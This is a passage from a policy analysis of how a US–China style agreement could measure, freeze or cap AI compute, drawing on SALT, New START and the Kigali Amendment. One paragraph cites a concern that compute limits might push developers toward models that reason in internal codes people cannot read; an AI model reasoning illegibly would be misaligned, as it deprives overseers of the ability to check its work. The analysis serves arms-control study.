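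Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The sources also say Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand. Counting compute toward the state that uses it could thus encourage the lagging state to build its own chip industry, but the results would take years to appear.

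Chinese firms can also respond by renting compute inside the United States, which the new rule does not cover. BIS has few tools there because a sale to a US company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained before the rule came out. American policy therefore counts Chinese users only when they rent outside the United States. An arms agreement would have to count rentals in both places. Otherwise, Chinese firms could move their rentals from Johor to Virginia and the machines would drop out of China's total.

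The laggard can reasonably object to any rule that treats a rented chip as equal to one it owns, because the leader can take the rented chip away. Lin reports that a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told Reuters that its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas compute. The agreement could reduce this problem by counting rented machines only while the contract runs and letting the laggard replace them afterward. But that would help little if the laggard could not buy or make the replacements.

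### American capacity abroad and the Diffusion Framework

Published figures give a rough minimum for American-owned compute abroad. American cloud companies own about 80% of the AI compute sold since 2022, but Epoch AI places only 72% of the compute supplied since then in the United States. So at least 8% of the total, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million, is American-owned and located in other countries. The true figure is higher because other organizations own some of the compute in the United States. The estimate is rough because the two shares date from different months. This minimum is close to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China in the spring.

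Part of the planned growth is in the Gulf, where OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, in May 2025. At about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the completed cluster would hold about a million. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

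The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have limited how much of American companies' compute could go abroad. It sorted countries into three tiers. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, eighteen close partners could import chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could import almost none, and all other countries faced caps. Large American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States.

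In the example, the leader's companies have 8 million of their 10 million H100-equivalents at home, so the requirement to keep half at home would have let them move another 3 million abroad. The ratio by territory would then have fallen from 8 to 1 to 5 to 1, while the ratio by owner stayed at 10 to 1. Defining a bloc is also hard. The United States drew up the framework's list of close partners without bargaining with a rival, and still split the European Union between two tiers.

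BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded the regulations, including the caps on middle-tier countries and the half-at-home requirement. In their place, BIS requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent if the required reports are filed. That exemption gives American companies an advantage over local ones and will probably increase the amount of compute that counts as American by owner but not by territory.

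### British and French submarines in 1972

In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether to count allies' launchers when limiting submarine missiles. Britain and France were building up missile submarines of their own. On 17 May 1972 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left 9 submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. The Soviet Union claimed the right to a corresponding increase if the allies exceeded the number of submarines they had in service or under construction when the agreement was signed.

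Semenov also said that the limits in the agreement only partly compensated for the American advantage, which included submarine bases abroad. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, rejected these arguments a week later. Both men repeated their positions on 26 May, the day the agreement was signed. The agreement bound only the two superpowers and did not count allied submarines, though it allowed the Soviet Union more submarine launchers than the United States. Each side could keep its own view of whether the extra launchers were partial compensation.

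In December 1982 Yuri Andropov again tried to have allied forces counted, offering to cut Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to the number that Britain and France had. The United States refused, and the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles left out the British and French forces. This record suggests that Washington would probably reject a formal count of compute by bloc, and China might have to seek a larger cap of its own in compensation.

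Semenov's matching clause is still worth considering. In the example, the agreement could allow the leader's allies their present 1 million H100-equivalents without counting them toward the leader's total. If the allies grew to 2 million, the laggard could add 1 million, doubling its own holding. The leader would have a reason to discourage its allies from building more, but would not have to order them to stop. The leader's obvious objection is that decisions made in London or Tokyo would raise its rival's cap.

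The laggard has a stronger case for counting allied compute than for counting allied submarines, because an American company can rent a French data center, while the United States could not rent a French submarine. A user count would include allied machines only if the leader's firms rent them, so it would meet part of the laggard's concern without requiring anyone to define a bloc.

### Double counting

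An attribution rule counts each machine only once if negotiators apply it to both sides. If they apply a different rule to each side, they can count some machines twice or miss them. Counting the leader by owner and the laggard by user gives totals of 10 million and 1.5 million, both of which include the 0.5 million that the laggard's firms rent. Counting the leader by territory and the laggard by owner leaves the leader's 2 million abroad out of both totals.

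Published estimates of the American lead sometimes mix rules in this way. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. It estimates that strictly enforcing controls on remote access and smuggling, and ending sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, would raise that ratio from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. In the example, the same method gives 8 million to 1.5 million, or 5.3:1, which is lower than the ratio under any of the four rules. The comparison is reasonable for judging export controls, but it would be a poor basis for caps because it leaves out most American-owned compute abroad.

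A shared register could prevent double counting. Each machine would initially count toward its owner's state. If a foreign firm rented more than a set amount of compute, the register would move the rented compute to the total of the renter's state. Under an equal ceiling, the owner's state would want to report the rental and the renter's state would want to deny it, so their reports would check each other. Under a freeze, this check would be weaker on the baseline date, when both states would want to claim the same machines.

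### Host states outside the agreement

A treaty between two states does not bind the other countries where their companies build data centers. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could refuse to admit inspectors, and without the host country's cooperation, counts of compute by owner or by user would be unreliable. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in a syndicated story on NDTV that even the narrower task of limiting Chinese rentals would involve some monitoring of data centers in several countries, particularly in Southeast Asia and Japan.

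The United States has chosen to pressure host countries. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule. These threats matter because the hosts want American chips, but hosts may look for another supplier. Huawei has already bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government.

An agreement that included China would remove much of that alternative, because both suppliers could refuse to sell to hosts that did not register their data centers and admit inspectors. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. Hosts would still want something in return. Most analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* say Malaysia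 stands to lose the most from the American rule, because it has gained the most from the region's data center boom. A guaranteed supply of chips for registered sites would give such countries a reason to cooperate.

Even with inspections, the two states would still have to decide how to treat compute that a host owns and uses itself. If the host can build without limit, it could end up with more compute than the laggard. If the host is capped, it becomes a third party to the agreement and will want a say in the formula.

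### Joint ownership

Many offshore projects have no single owner. Under the plan its partners announced, G42 would build Stargate UAE, and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it. The site counts as Emirati if compute is assigned by territory. If it is assigned by owner, the answer depends on who holds the shares in the buildings and in the chips, and these may be different companies. If it is assigned by user, the answer depends on who rents the capacity each year.

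Suppose a company from the leading state holds 51% of a data center with 200,000 H100-equivalents, and a fund in the host country holds the rest. If all of the compute counts toward the majority owner's state, the company can remove all 200,000 from the leader's count by selling a 2% stake. If the compute is divided in proportion to shareholding, the same sale would move only 4,000. But a minority shareholder with the right to run the site could still use all of it, so the agreement would also need a test of control.

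Holland & Knight reads the November 2026 rule as requiring exporters to look at who controls a data center's customers as well as who owns them. If a foreign data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. A treaty could adopt a similar presumption by counting a jointly owned site's full compute against each party with a stake in it until the owners document who controls the machines. This would temporarily count some compute twice, but it would give the owners a strong reason to produce the records.

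## Freezing current levels

A freeze limits each state to the AI compute it held on a baseline date. In the invented example, the leader stays at 10 million H100-equivalents and the laggard at 1 million, instead of growing to 80 million and 8 million in three years.

A freeze is attractive because no state has to dismantle anything, and negotiators only have to agree on a date and a way of counting, not on a common number or a fair ratio. But it gives the largest allowance to the state that has built the most, and a state with a tenth of the leader's compute has to stay at that level for as long as the agreement lasts. It can also prompt states to build faster before the date.

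### The baseline date and the count

Suppose the two states agree to freeze their stocks at the levels they hold a year from now. At their usual rate of growth, they would then have 20 million and 2 million chips. If each buys 50% more chips than planned, they reach 25 million and 2.5 million. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but the difference has grown from 9 million to 22.5 million. If only the leader can get the extra chips, the ratio rises to 12.5 to 1.

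A date in the past removes this temptation, and sales records would help negotiators reconstruct what each side held. But the earlier the date, the more machines the two states must switch off. A year before the agreement they held 5 million and 0.5 million, so a freeze at those levels would require each to switch off half its hardware. The day before the talks become public is probably the best compromise.

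The historical evidence on how much states rush to build before a freeze is weak. Soviet land-based missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), according to Russian Life (2007), while the United States added none. But the buildup began before the talks, and the Soviet Union might have built just as many missiles without them.

Once the states have a date, they must declare the chips they hold. A freeze gives them less reason to hide chips than an equal ceiling does. Under a freeze, a state that hides 200,000 chips lowers its cap by 200,000, so it ends up with the same total as if it had declared them. Under an equal ceiling, it would have the hidden chips on top of its full cap. A state may still hide some chips to keep them away from inspectors, but it is more likely to overstate its holdings, which inspectors can deal with by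 counting only the chips they have seen. China would therefore have to show inspectors its smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or lose that much from its cap. It might want a promise that Washington would not use the register to prosecute the dealers.

Most of the hardware should be easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of one proposed US–China deal, estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments can declare. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the same proposal, adds that the two governments could order chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers. But the remaining 1% of the two countries' 11 million H100-equivalents would be 110,000. If the country with less compute held all of them, its true stock would be 11% larger than its declared stock.

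### Chips on order and unfinished data centers

On any baseline date, companies will have chips on order and data centers half built. Anthropic alone signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to a headline in The Information.

Suppose the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents installed and another 10 million on order, while the laggard has 1 million installed and 0.5 million on order. If the freeze counts only installed chips, the caps are 10 million and 1 million, or 10 to 1. If it also lets companies complete their orders, the caps become 20 million and 1.5 million, or about 13 to 1. Counting orders would also encourage companies to sign as many contracts as possible before the freeze date, since signing costs far less than building.

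Under the stricter rule, companies would have to cancel orders and leave buildings empty, so a freeze on installed chips could be very expensive even though nobody would have to scrap a machine. A compromise would be to count chips that have already reached their owner and let companies finish their buildings but fill them only with replacement chips. Inspectors would then have to check deliveries, because a finished building looks much the same from above whether it is full or empty.

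### Replacing old chips

Chips wear out, so a freeze without replacements would slowly become a ban. But if each state may replace its chips one for one and the new chips are twice as fast, the leader goes from 10 million to 20 million H100-equivalents and the laggard from 1 million to 2 million. The difference between them doubles from 9 million to 18 million, even though neither state has broken the rules or increased its number of chips.

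One-for-one replacement helps the state with the weakest chips the most. A state that swaps an H20 for a B200 gets almost 17 times the computing power. In the earlier comparison of units, the leader had 4 million B200s and the laggard had 4 million weaker chips. If the laggard could replace all of its chips with B200s, it would reach 10 million H100-equivalents and match the leader, even though the freeze is supposed to keep it behind. The leader could prevent this by refusing to sell B200s, and the laggard would then depend on the chips its own factories could make.

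A freeze in megawatts also leaves room for upgrades. The laggard's 2,100 megawatts would support about 2.1 million H100-equivalents if its hardware became as efficient as the leader's. Only a freeze on computing power keeps the two states at 10 million and 1 million H100-equivalents. An owner would then have to retire five H100s for every two B200s it installed. Even that freeze allows some improvement through better memory and algorithms.

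The laggard also needs a supply of replacement chips. If its chips last five years and it can obtain only 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, its stock will fall to 500,000, even if its cap is higher. It would therefore have good reason to insist on a guaranteed right to buy replacements.

### The missile freeze of 1972

The best-known freeze between rival powers is the Interim Agreement that ended SALT I in May 1972. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States had 1,054 such launchers and was building no more. The Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including some unfinished ones, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

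The negotiators had to settle the same details that a compute freeze would raise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), which includes the text and its attached statements, has two baseline dates. Neither side could start building a land-based launcher after 1 July 1972, but the limits on submarines and their missiles were based on the numbers operational or under construction on the day of signature. The agreement did not enter into force until 3 October, so both sides promised to observe it from the day they signed.

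They could also complete land-based launchers that were under active construction when the agreement was signed. This helped only the Soviet Union, because the United States had none under construction.

The replacement rules were detailed:

| Item | What the agreement allowed |
|---|---|
| Missiles in existing silos | Replacement with newer models |
| Silo size | Growth of no more than 10–15% over present dimensions |
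| Launchers for light or older missiles | No conversion into launchers for modern heavy missiles |
| American submarine launchers | From 656 up to 710, if the United States removed an equal number of old launchers |
| Soviet submarine launchers | From 740 up to 950, on the same condition |
| Old launchers | Dismantling to begin when the replacement submarine started sea trials |

These rules restrained upgrades less than they seemed to. A silo made 15% wider and 15% deeper would have 52% more volume. The Soviet delegation also refused to define a heavy missile. The Americans issued their own definition, based on the largest light missile then in service, but it did not bind the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that undefined terms left room for new Soviet missiles. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a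 Meeting of the National Security Council*, James Schlesinger told American leaders that the Soviet Union would probably replace both of its main land-based missiles with new types by the end of the decade.

The agreement also left out mobile land-based missiles. The United States wanted to ban them because limits on them would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union argued that a freeze should not apply to a weapon that neither side had. The United States withdrew its demand and declared that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. A compute freeze would face the same problem with any new AI hardware that its definition of a chip did not cover.

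### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

The United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was still adding them. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper written to defend the agreement, says the choice was therefore whether to stop the Soviet advantage from growing. The agreement did not limit warheads, and the United States was fitting its newest Minuteman missiles with several each, which would raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100.

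According to Senate testimony from July 1972, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), supporters made this defense by comparing the agreed levels with what the two sides would probably have had after five years without a deal, not with the levels at the start of the talks, when the Soviet Union had fewer missiles. The same comparison makes a compute freeze look good for the laggard, which would be 72 million H100-equivalents behind after three years without a deal but 9 million behind under the freeze. This argument is only as convincing as the forecast, and a laggard that expects to catch up will reject it.

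A state that is already building gives up more under a freeze than one that is still designing. In February 1972 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that a freeze might stop a Soviet submarine program already under way while the United States prepared a new one. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he thought the American program was timed to start just after the freeze expired.

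Which side was ahead in 1972 depended on what one counted:

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, before any replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Warheads on land-based missiles after the Minuteman upgrade | about 2,150 | 1,618, at one per launcher |

The Soviet Union led by about 1.5 to 1 in land-based launchers, but the United States would lead by 1.3 to 1 in land-based warheads until the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its missiles. Soviet missiles could carry a much heavier payload. The agreement also left out bombers, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out, and the United States had more of them. Each government could therefore tell its generals that it had kept an advantage.

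Many in Congress were still unhappy with the launcher totals. Senator Henry Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels below the Soviet Union's. The Nixon administration came to support it, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*. The amendment became part of Public Law 92-448 of 30 September 1972, the *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973). At Vladivostok in November 1974, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal totals of 2,400 missiles and bombers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

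China would have more to object to in a freeze than Jackson did. The United States was behind by 1.5 to 1 on the measure that the agreement froze, but it was ahead on others that mattered. China is behind by about 7 to 1 in computing power. The gap would be smaller if chips were counted instead, but China would still be behind. Chinese negotiators could hardly tell critics at home that another measure of compute made up for the inequality.

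### Proposals to hold down compute today

Several current proposals would restrict the supply of compute, but few specify how much each state could keep. One appeared in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal called Plan A, which slows progress in algorithms while the stock of chips keeps growing. A contributor who had worked on the scenario for months preferred a variant he called "Plan A*", which would let research on algorithms continue but severely restrict compute to slow the effects of that research. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds, but gave no calculation.

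Another participant argued that governments are much better at controlling chips and factories than research. He imagined regulators in several countries arguing for months over whether a published training method was dangerous while companies copied it. He favored going beyond a freeze by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines. He expected it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced systems again.

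The research group Forethought makes the most careful case for a hardware freeze in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. It worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software with little human help. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times faster. Under the deal called Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. By that estimate, if the deal collapsed then, the explosion would happen about 25 times faster than if compute had stayed at its original level. Forethought suggests banning new compute and new chip factories at the start and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software.

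It also gives two arguments against freezing hardware. Developers with less hardware may turn to smaller models that reason in internal codes people can't read, instead of large models that reason in readable text. Advances in software also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought does not claim to know which approach is safer, but it would start by freezing hardware because that decision is easier to reverse. Governments can allow more chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centers that companies had already built.

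A freeze also makes hidden chips more valuable, and the lower the frozen level, the better inspectors have to be at finding them. In one branch of *AI 2040*, China has a secret stock of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's 200 million. If the two states in the invented example froze at their current levels, they would have 11 million between them, and the same secret stock would equal 4.5% of that total and half of the laggard's declared holding.

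Another argument for starting with a freeze is that it should be quicker to agree, since the parties can use numbers that already exist. SALT gives this some support. The talks began in November 1969, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and produced the freeze in two and a half years. Negotiations for an equal limit started in November 1972 and took until June 1979 to produce a signed treaty. But the second treaty also covered bombers and multiple warheads, which made it harder to negotiate. Compute can also grow a lot in two and a half years. If the invented pair kept building during talks that long, the leader would reach about 57 million H100-equivalents and the laggard about 5.7 million before the freeze began.

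The state that is behind may still hold up the talks. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion expected China to reject any pause that left its models a year behind America's, and to demand parity or at least the right to build up to it. Continuations, a blog that favors a negotiated pause, proposes letting nations that are far behind build more large data centers to serve their own populations. The proposal is meant for countries other than the United States and China, but China could make the same argument.

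An unequal freeze is easier to accept if it is temporary. The Interim Agreement was to last five years, and its limits were not to prejudice the terms of a later treaty. Five years is too long for compute. Without a deal, the leader in the example would grow from 10 million to 320 million H100-equivalents in that time, so both sides would be giving up a great deal of growth under limits based on one early count. They would give up less in a freeze of a year or two. The freeze would also need to cover new chip factories. Otherwise, Dobrynin's complaint would apply again, and one state could spend the freeze preparing to build faster than its rival as soon as it ended.

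## Equal ceilings and room to catch up

Under an equal ceiling, both states have the same limit, C, and the rule's effect on each depends almost entirely on where negotiators set C.

### Where the ceiling lies

The leader's headroom, or limit minus holding, is C − L, and the laggard's is C − F. A negative result is the amount a state must give up. For the invented pair, which hold 10 million and 1 million H100-equivalents, four possible ceilings give these results, in millions:

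| Ceiling | Leader's headroom | Laggard's headroom | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0 | Leader gives up 90%; laggard stays where it is |
| 3 | −7 | 2 | Leader gives up 70%; laggard may triple |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | Leader stops; laggard may grow tenfold |
| 20 | 10 | 19 | Leader may double; laggard may grow twentyfold |

The laggard has 9 million more headroom than the leader at any ceiling, because the difference between the two formulas is L − F. Raising the ceiling by a million gives each side a million more. Negotiators who argue over C are therefore arguing over whether the gap should close through cuts by the leader, growth by the laggard, or both.

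A ceiling at or below the laggard's holding makes the two states equal as soon as the leader has finished its cuts, and neither state builds more compute. The leader bears nearly all of the burden, so it would probably need a very strong reason to agree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario with such a reason. In it, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if American development continues, and the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Monitoring falls mostly on the United States because China has so little compute. China might also get older American models or a share of the economic benefits in return.

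A ceiling between the two holdings requires the leader to cut and allows the laggard to build. At the midpoint, 5.5 million, the leader gives up as much as the laggard may gain. A ceiling at the leader's holding requires no cuts but stops the leader's growth.

A ceiling well above what the leader holds lets the gap widen before it closes. If C is 20 million and both states keep doubling every year, the leader reaches the ceiling after one year, when the laggard has 2 million. The gap has by then grown from 9 million to 18 million, and the laggard needs another 3.3 years to close it.

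In practice, the two sides may not know whether a ceiling requires China to cut its compute. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Under a ceiling of 3 million, China might be able to add as many as 1.2 million or have to give up as many as 1.8 million. Its negotiators would probably know which was true well before the Americans did.

### How long the laggard takes to fill its headroom

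A laggard that starts with a holding of F and doubles it every year needs log₂(C/F) years to reach a ceiling of C. That is about 1.6 years for a ceiling of 3 million and 3.3 years for one of 10 million. Until then, both states have the same legal limit, but the leader has more hardware. If both use all their hardware throughout those 3.3 years, the leader performs about 2.6 times as much computation as the laggard.

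The wait could be much longer if the laggard can't get the chips. The last column below shows the case where it can get only 500,000 H100-equivalents a year and chips last five years. The ceiling is 10 million, and all figures are in millions.

| Years | Leader | Laggard, doubling every year | Laggard, with limited supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
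| 3 | 10 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

With limited supply the laggard levels off at 2.5 million, or five years of deliveries, and never uses the other three-quarters of its allowance.

China is closer to the last column than to the one before it. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is their major constraint. Brookings adds that capital is also short, particularly among startups, so some firms could not fill their share of the headroom even if they were free to buy chips. A ceiling of 16 million H100-equivalents, about what American cloud companies own, would give China some 13 million of headroom by ChinaTalk's median count. That is almost 15 times the 0.9 million that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese-made chips.

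American export policy would therefore largely decide how fast China caught up. Phillips-Robins and Tan criticize a rule that would let China buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do. They say this could mean 2 million sales. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so that many sales would more than double the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China. A Chinese negotiator has good reason to treat an equal ceiling as little better than a freeze if it doesn't include a right to buy chips.

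The leader has a reason to hesitate over that right, because a laggard that has filled its headroom would be more dangerous if it cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which a state six months behind secretly resumes its research. In the main example, that state needs 12 months to catch up. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers are illustrative, and whether equality is safer than an American lead is a separate question.

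### The Vladivostok ceiling of 1974

Published AI proposals offer little guidance on where to set an equal ceiling for national holdings, and arms control offers more. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set thresholds only for training or processing speed, not for a country's total holdings. One of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training above 10^25 FLOP.

When Gerald Ford met Leonid Brezhnev at Vladivostok in November 1974, the two sides had already agreed on a framework for a second strategic arms treaty. Ford recalled, in an account held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, that they still had to decide on the numbers and whether those should be equal. The alternative was to let the Soviet Union have more launchers and the United States more missiles with multiple warheads. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed Ford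 to insist on equal numbers of missiles.

Ford and Brezhnev chose equality. The Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire*, a document that Henry Kissinger handed to the Soviet ambassador that December, sets out the terms:

| Subject | What each side agreed to |
|---|---|
| Total | No more than 2,400 land-based launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers |
| Missiles with multiple warheads | No more than 1,320 within that total |
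| Mix of forces | Free choice, except for a ban on new land-based launchers |
| Bombers with missiles of more than 600 km range | Each such missile counts as one delivery vehicle |
| Period | October 1977 to the end of 1985 |
| Next step | Talks on further limits and possible reductions by 1980–81 |

The ceiling was close to the number of missiles the Soviet Union already had. In 1972 the Soviet Union had 2,358 missile launchers on land and in submarines, and the United States had 1,710. If those totals still held in 1974, the Soviet Union had room for only 42 bombers before it had to retire other weapons, while the United States had room for 690 more weapons, some of it filled by its larger bomber force. On this measure the United States was the laggard with room to catch up. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favored building up American forces within the limits, according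 to NZPA's *U.S. view of Vladivostok*. An editorial in Aviation Week (1974) observed that the agreement let both countries do much of what they already had in mind.

The sublimit on missiles with multiple warheads is worth copying. A compute agreement could set one ceiling on all AI hardware and a lower one on chips linked into clusters large enough for frontier training. Each state could then divide the rest as it liked between commercial services and smaller research projects.

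The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the ceiling of 2,400 and lowered it to 2,250 from 1 January 1981, according to the text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. An equal ceiling can therefore start at a level that requires few cuts and drop on a fixed date. However, the United States never ratified the treaty, so it does not show that a government will make the later cuts when they are due.

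### Russia's unused launchers under New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) is the clearest case of a ceiling set between two states' holdings. It allowed the United States and Russia 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Collina's *Russia Below Some New START Limits* gives the starting counts as 521 for Russia and 882 for the United States. The ceiling was almost exactly midway between them, so Russia could add 179 while the United States had to remove 182. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, and both countries had seven years to comply.

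The treaty also limited deployed warheads to 1,550 and launchers of all kinds, deployed or not, to 800. Russia was already just under the warhead limit, at 1,537, but 65 over the launcher limit. Its warhead count was low partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Russia had about 850 warheads in storage for 77 bombers.

Republican critics complained that the treaty set equal ceilings but required real cuts mainly from the United States. Senator Jon Kyl called it perhaps the first bilateral treaty to produce unilateral American reductions. The critics also had reason to expect Russia to use its headroom. Russia had been retiring old missiles during the negotiations and planned new ones, and Vladimir Putin said missile production must double from 2013.

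Russia hardly used the headroom at all:

| Date | Russia, deployed | United States, deployed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 521 | 882 | 361 |
| September 2020 | 510 | 675 | 165 |
| September 2021 | 527 | 665 | 138 |
| September 2022 | 540 | 659 | 119 |

The first row is from Collina, and the others are from the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2020), the Arms Control Association and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a website that follows the Russian arsenal. The difference fell by 242 in eleven and a half years, 223 from American cuts and 19 from Russian additions. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the next set of figures has only "Not provided" in the Russian column (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023).

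The warhead limit may explain why Russia left 160 launcher places empty. In September 2022 it declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum, while the United States declared 1,420. Russia had fewer launchers but put more warheads on each, so adding launchers would have gained it little under that limit. A state that is behind in compute could be in a similar position if it cared mainly about training and faced a cap on training runs alongside a high ceiling on its compute stock. But a state that wants to sell AI services always has a use for more chips, so Russia's restraint is weak evidence that China would choose to leave headroom unused.

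### Later dates and larger baselines in the Kigali Amendment

Headroom does not require equality. An agreement could give the leader none and the laggard 2 million, which would produce limits of 10 million and 3 million. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 does something similar for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. Countries added it to the Montreal Protocol, and each must reduce its production and consumption from its own baseline. The rules for consumption, in the treaty text that the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) reproduces, favor developing countries:

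| | Most developed countries | Most developing countries | Ten hot developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average HFC use in | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Added share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 90% of baseline from 2019 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| First limit below baseline | 90% from 2019 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

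HCFCs are the older refrigerants that HFCs were replacing, so a country still using many HCFCs in its baseline years gets an allowance for the switch. China belongs to the larger group of developing countries. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among the ten countries with the latest dates.

The later baseline years raise a developing country's limits more than its larger HCFC share does. Suppose a developed and a developing country each used 100 units of HFCs a year in 2011–13 and have an HCFC baseline of 100. The developed country's HFC baseline is 115. If the developing country's use then grows by 10% a year, it averages 236 in 2020–22, and adding 65 for HCFCs brings its HFC baseline to about 301. In 2024 the developed country may use 69 units and the developing country 301. Their final limits also differ, at about 17 and 60, because the cuts are percentages of unequal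 baselines.

Baseline years that come after signing give a country a reason to increase its use. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft for the tenth anniversary, reports that consumption and production in developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell well ahead of their obligations, which it calls a significant achievement. It may be one, but 2022 was also the last baseline year for most of them, and the totals cannot show whether some governments or firms had bought more than they needed. The incentive to overbuy would be much stronger with AI chips, which are useful even without their effect on the baseline. If the invented agreement set the laggard's baseline two years after signature, the laggard would have 4 million H100-equivalents by then at its usual growth rate, and more if it bought faster.

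Kigali has nevertheless kept very different countries in one agreement. By July 2026, 173 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, and almost all of the larger group of developing countries had met the first freeze. A common fund had also helped by approving $172 million for the first stage of national plans in 91 countries. For compute, the closest equivalent to this funding would probably be guaranteed access to chips.

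### Convergence schedules

A convergence schedule begins with limits that differ and brings them to a common ceiling over a fixed number of years. If the limits move by equal amounts each year for T years, then after t years they are:

CL(t) = L + (C − L) × t/T

CF(t) = F + (C − F) × t/T

If the two states' limits meet at a common ceiling of 5 million after five years, the leader's limit falls by 1 million a year and the laggard's rises by 800,000. The last column shows how many of the leader's present chips would still work if each chip lasts five years and the leader has been doubling its stock annually. All amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

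| Years | Leader's limit | Laggard's limit | Difference | Ratio | Leader's present chips still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10 to 1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 5 to 1 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 3.1 to 1 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 to 1 | 7.7 |
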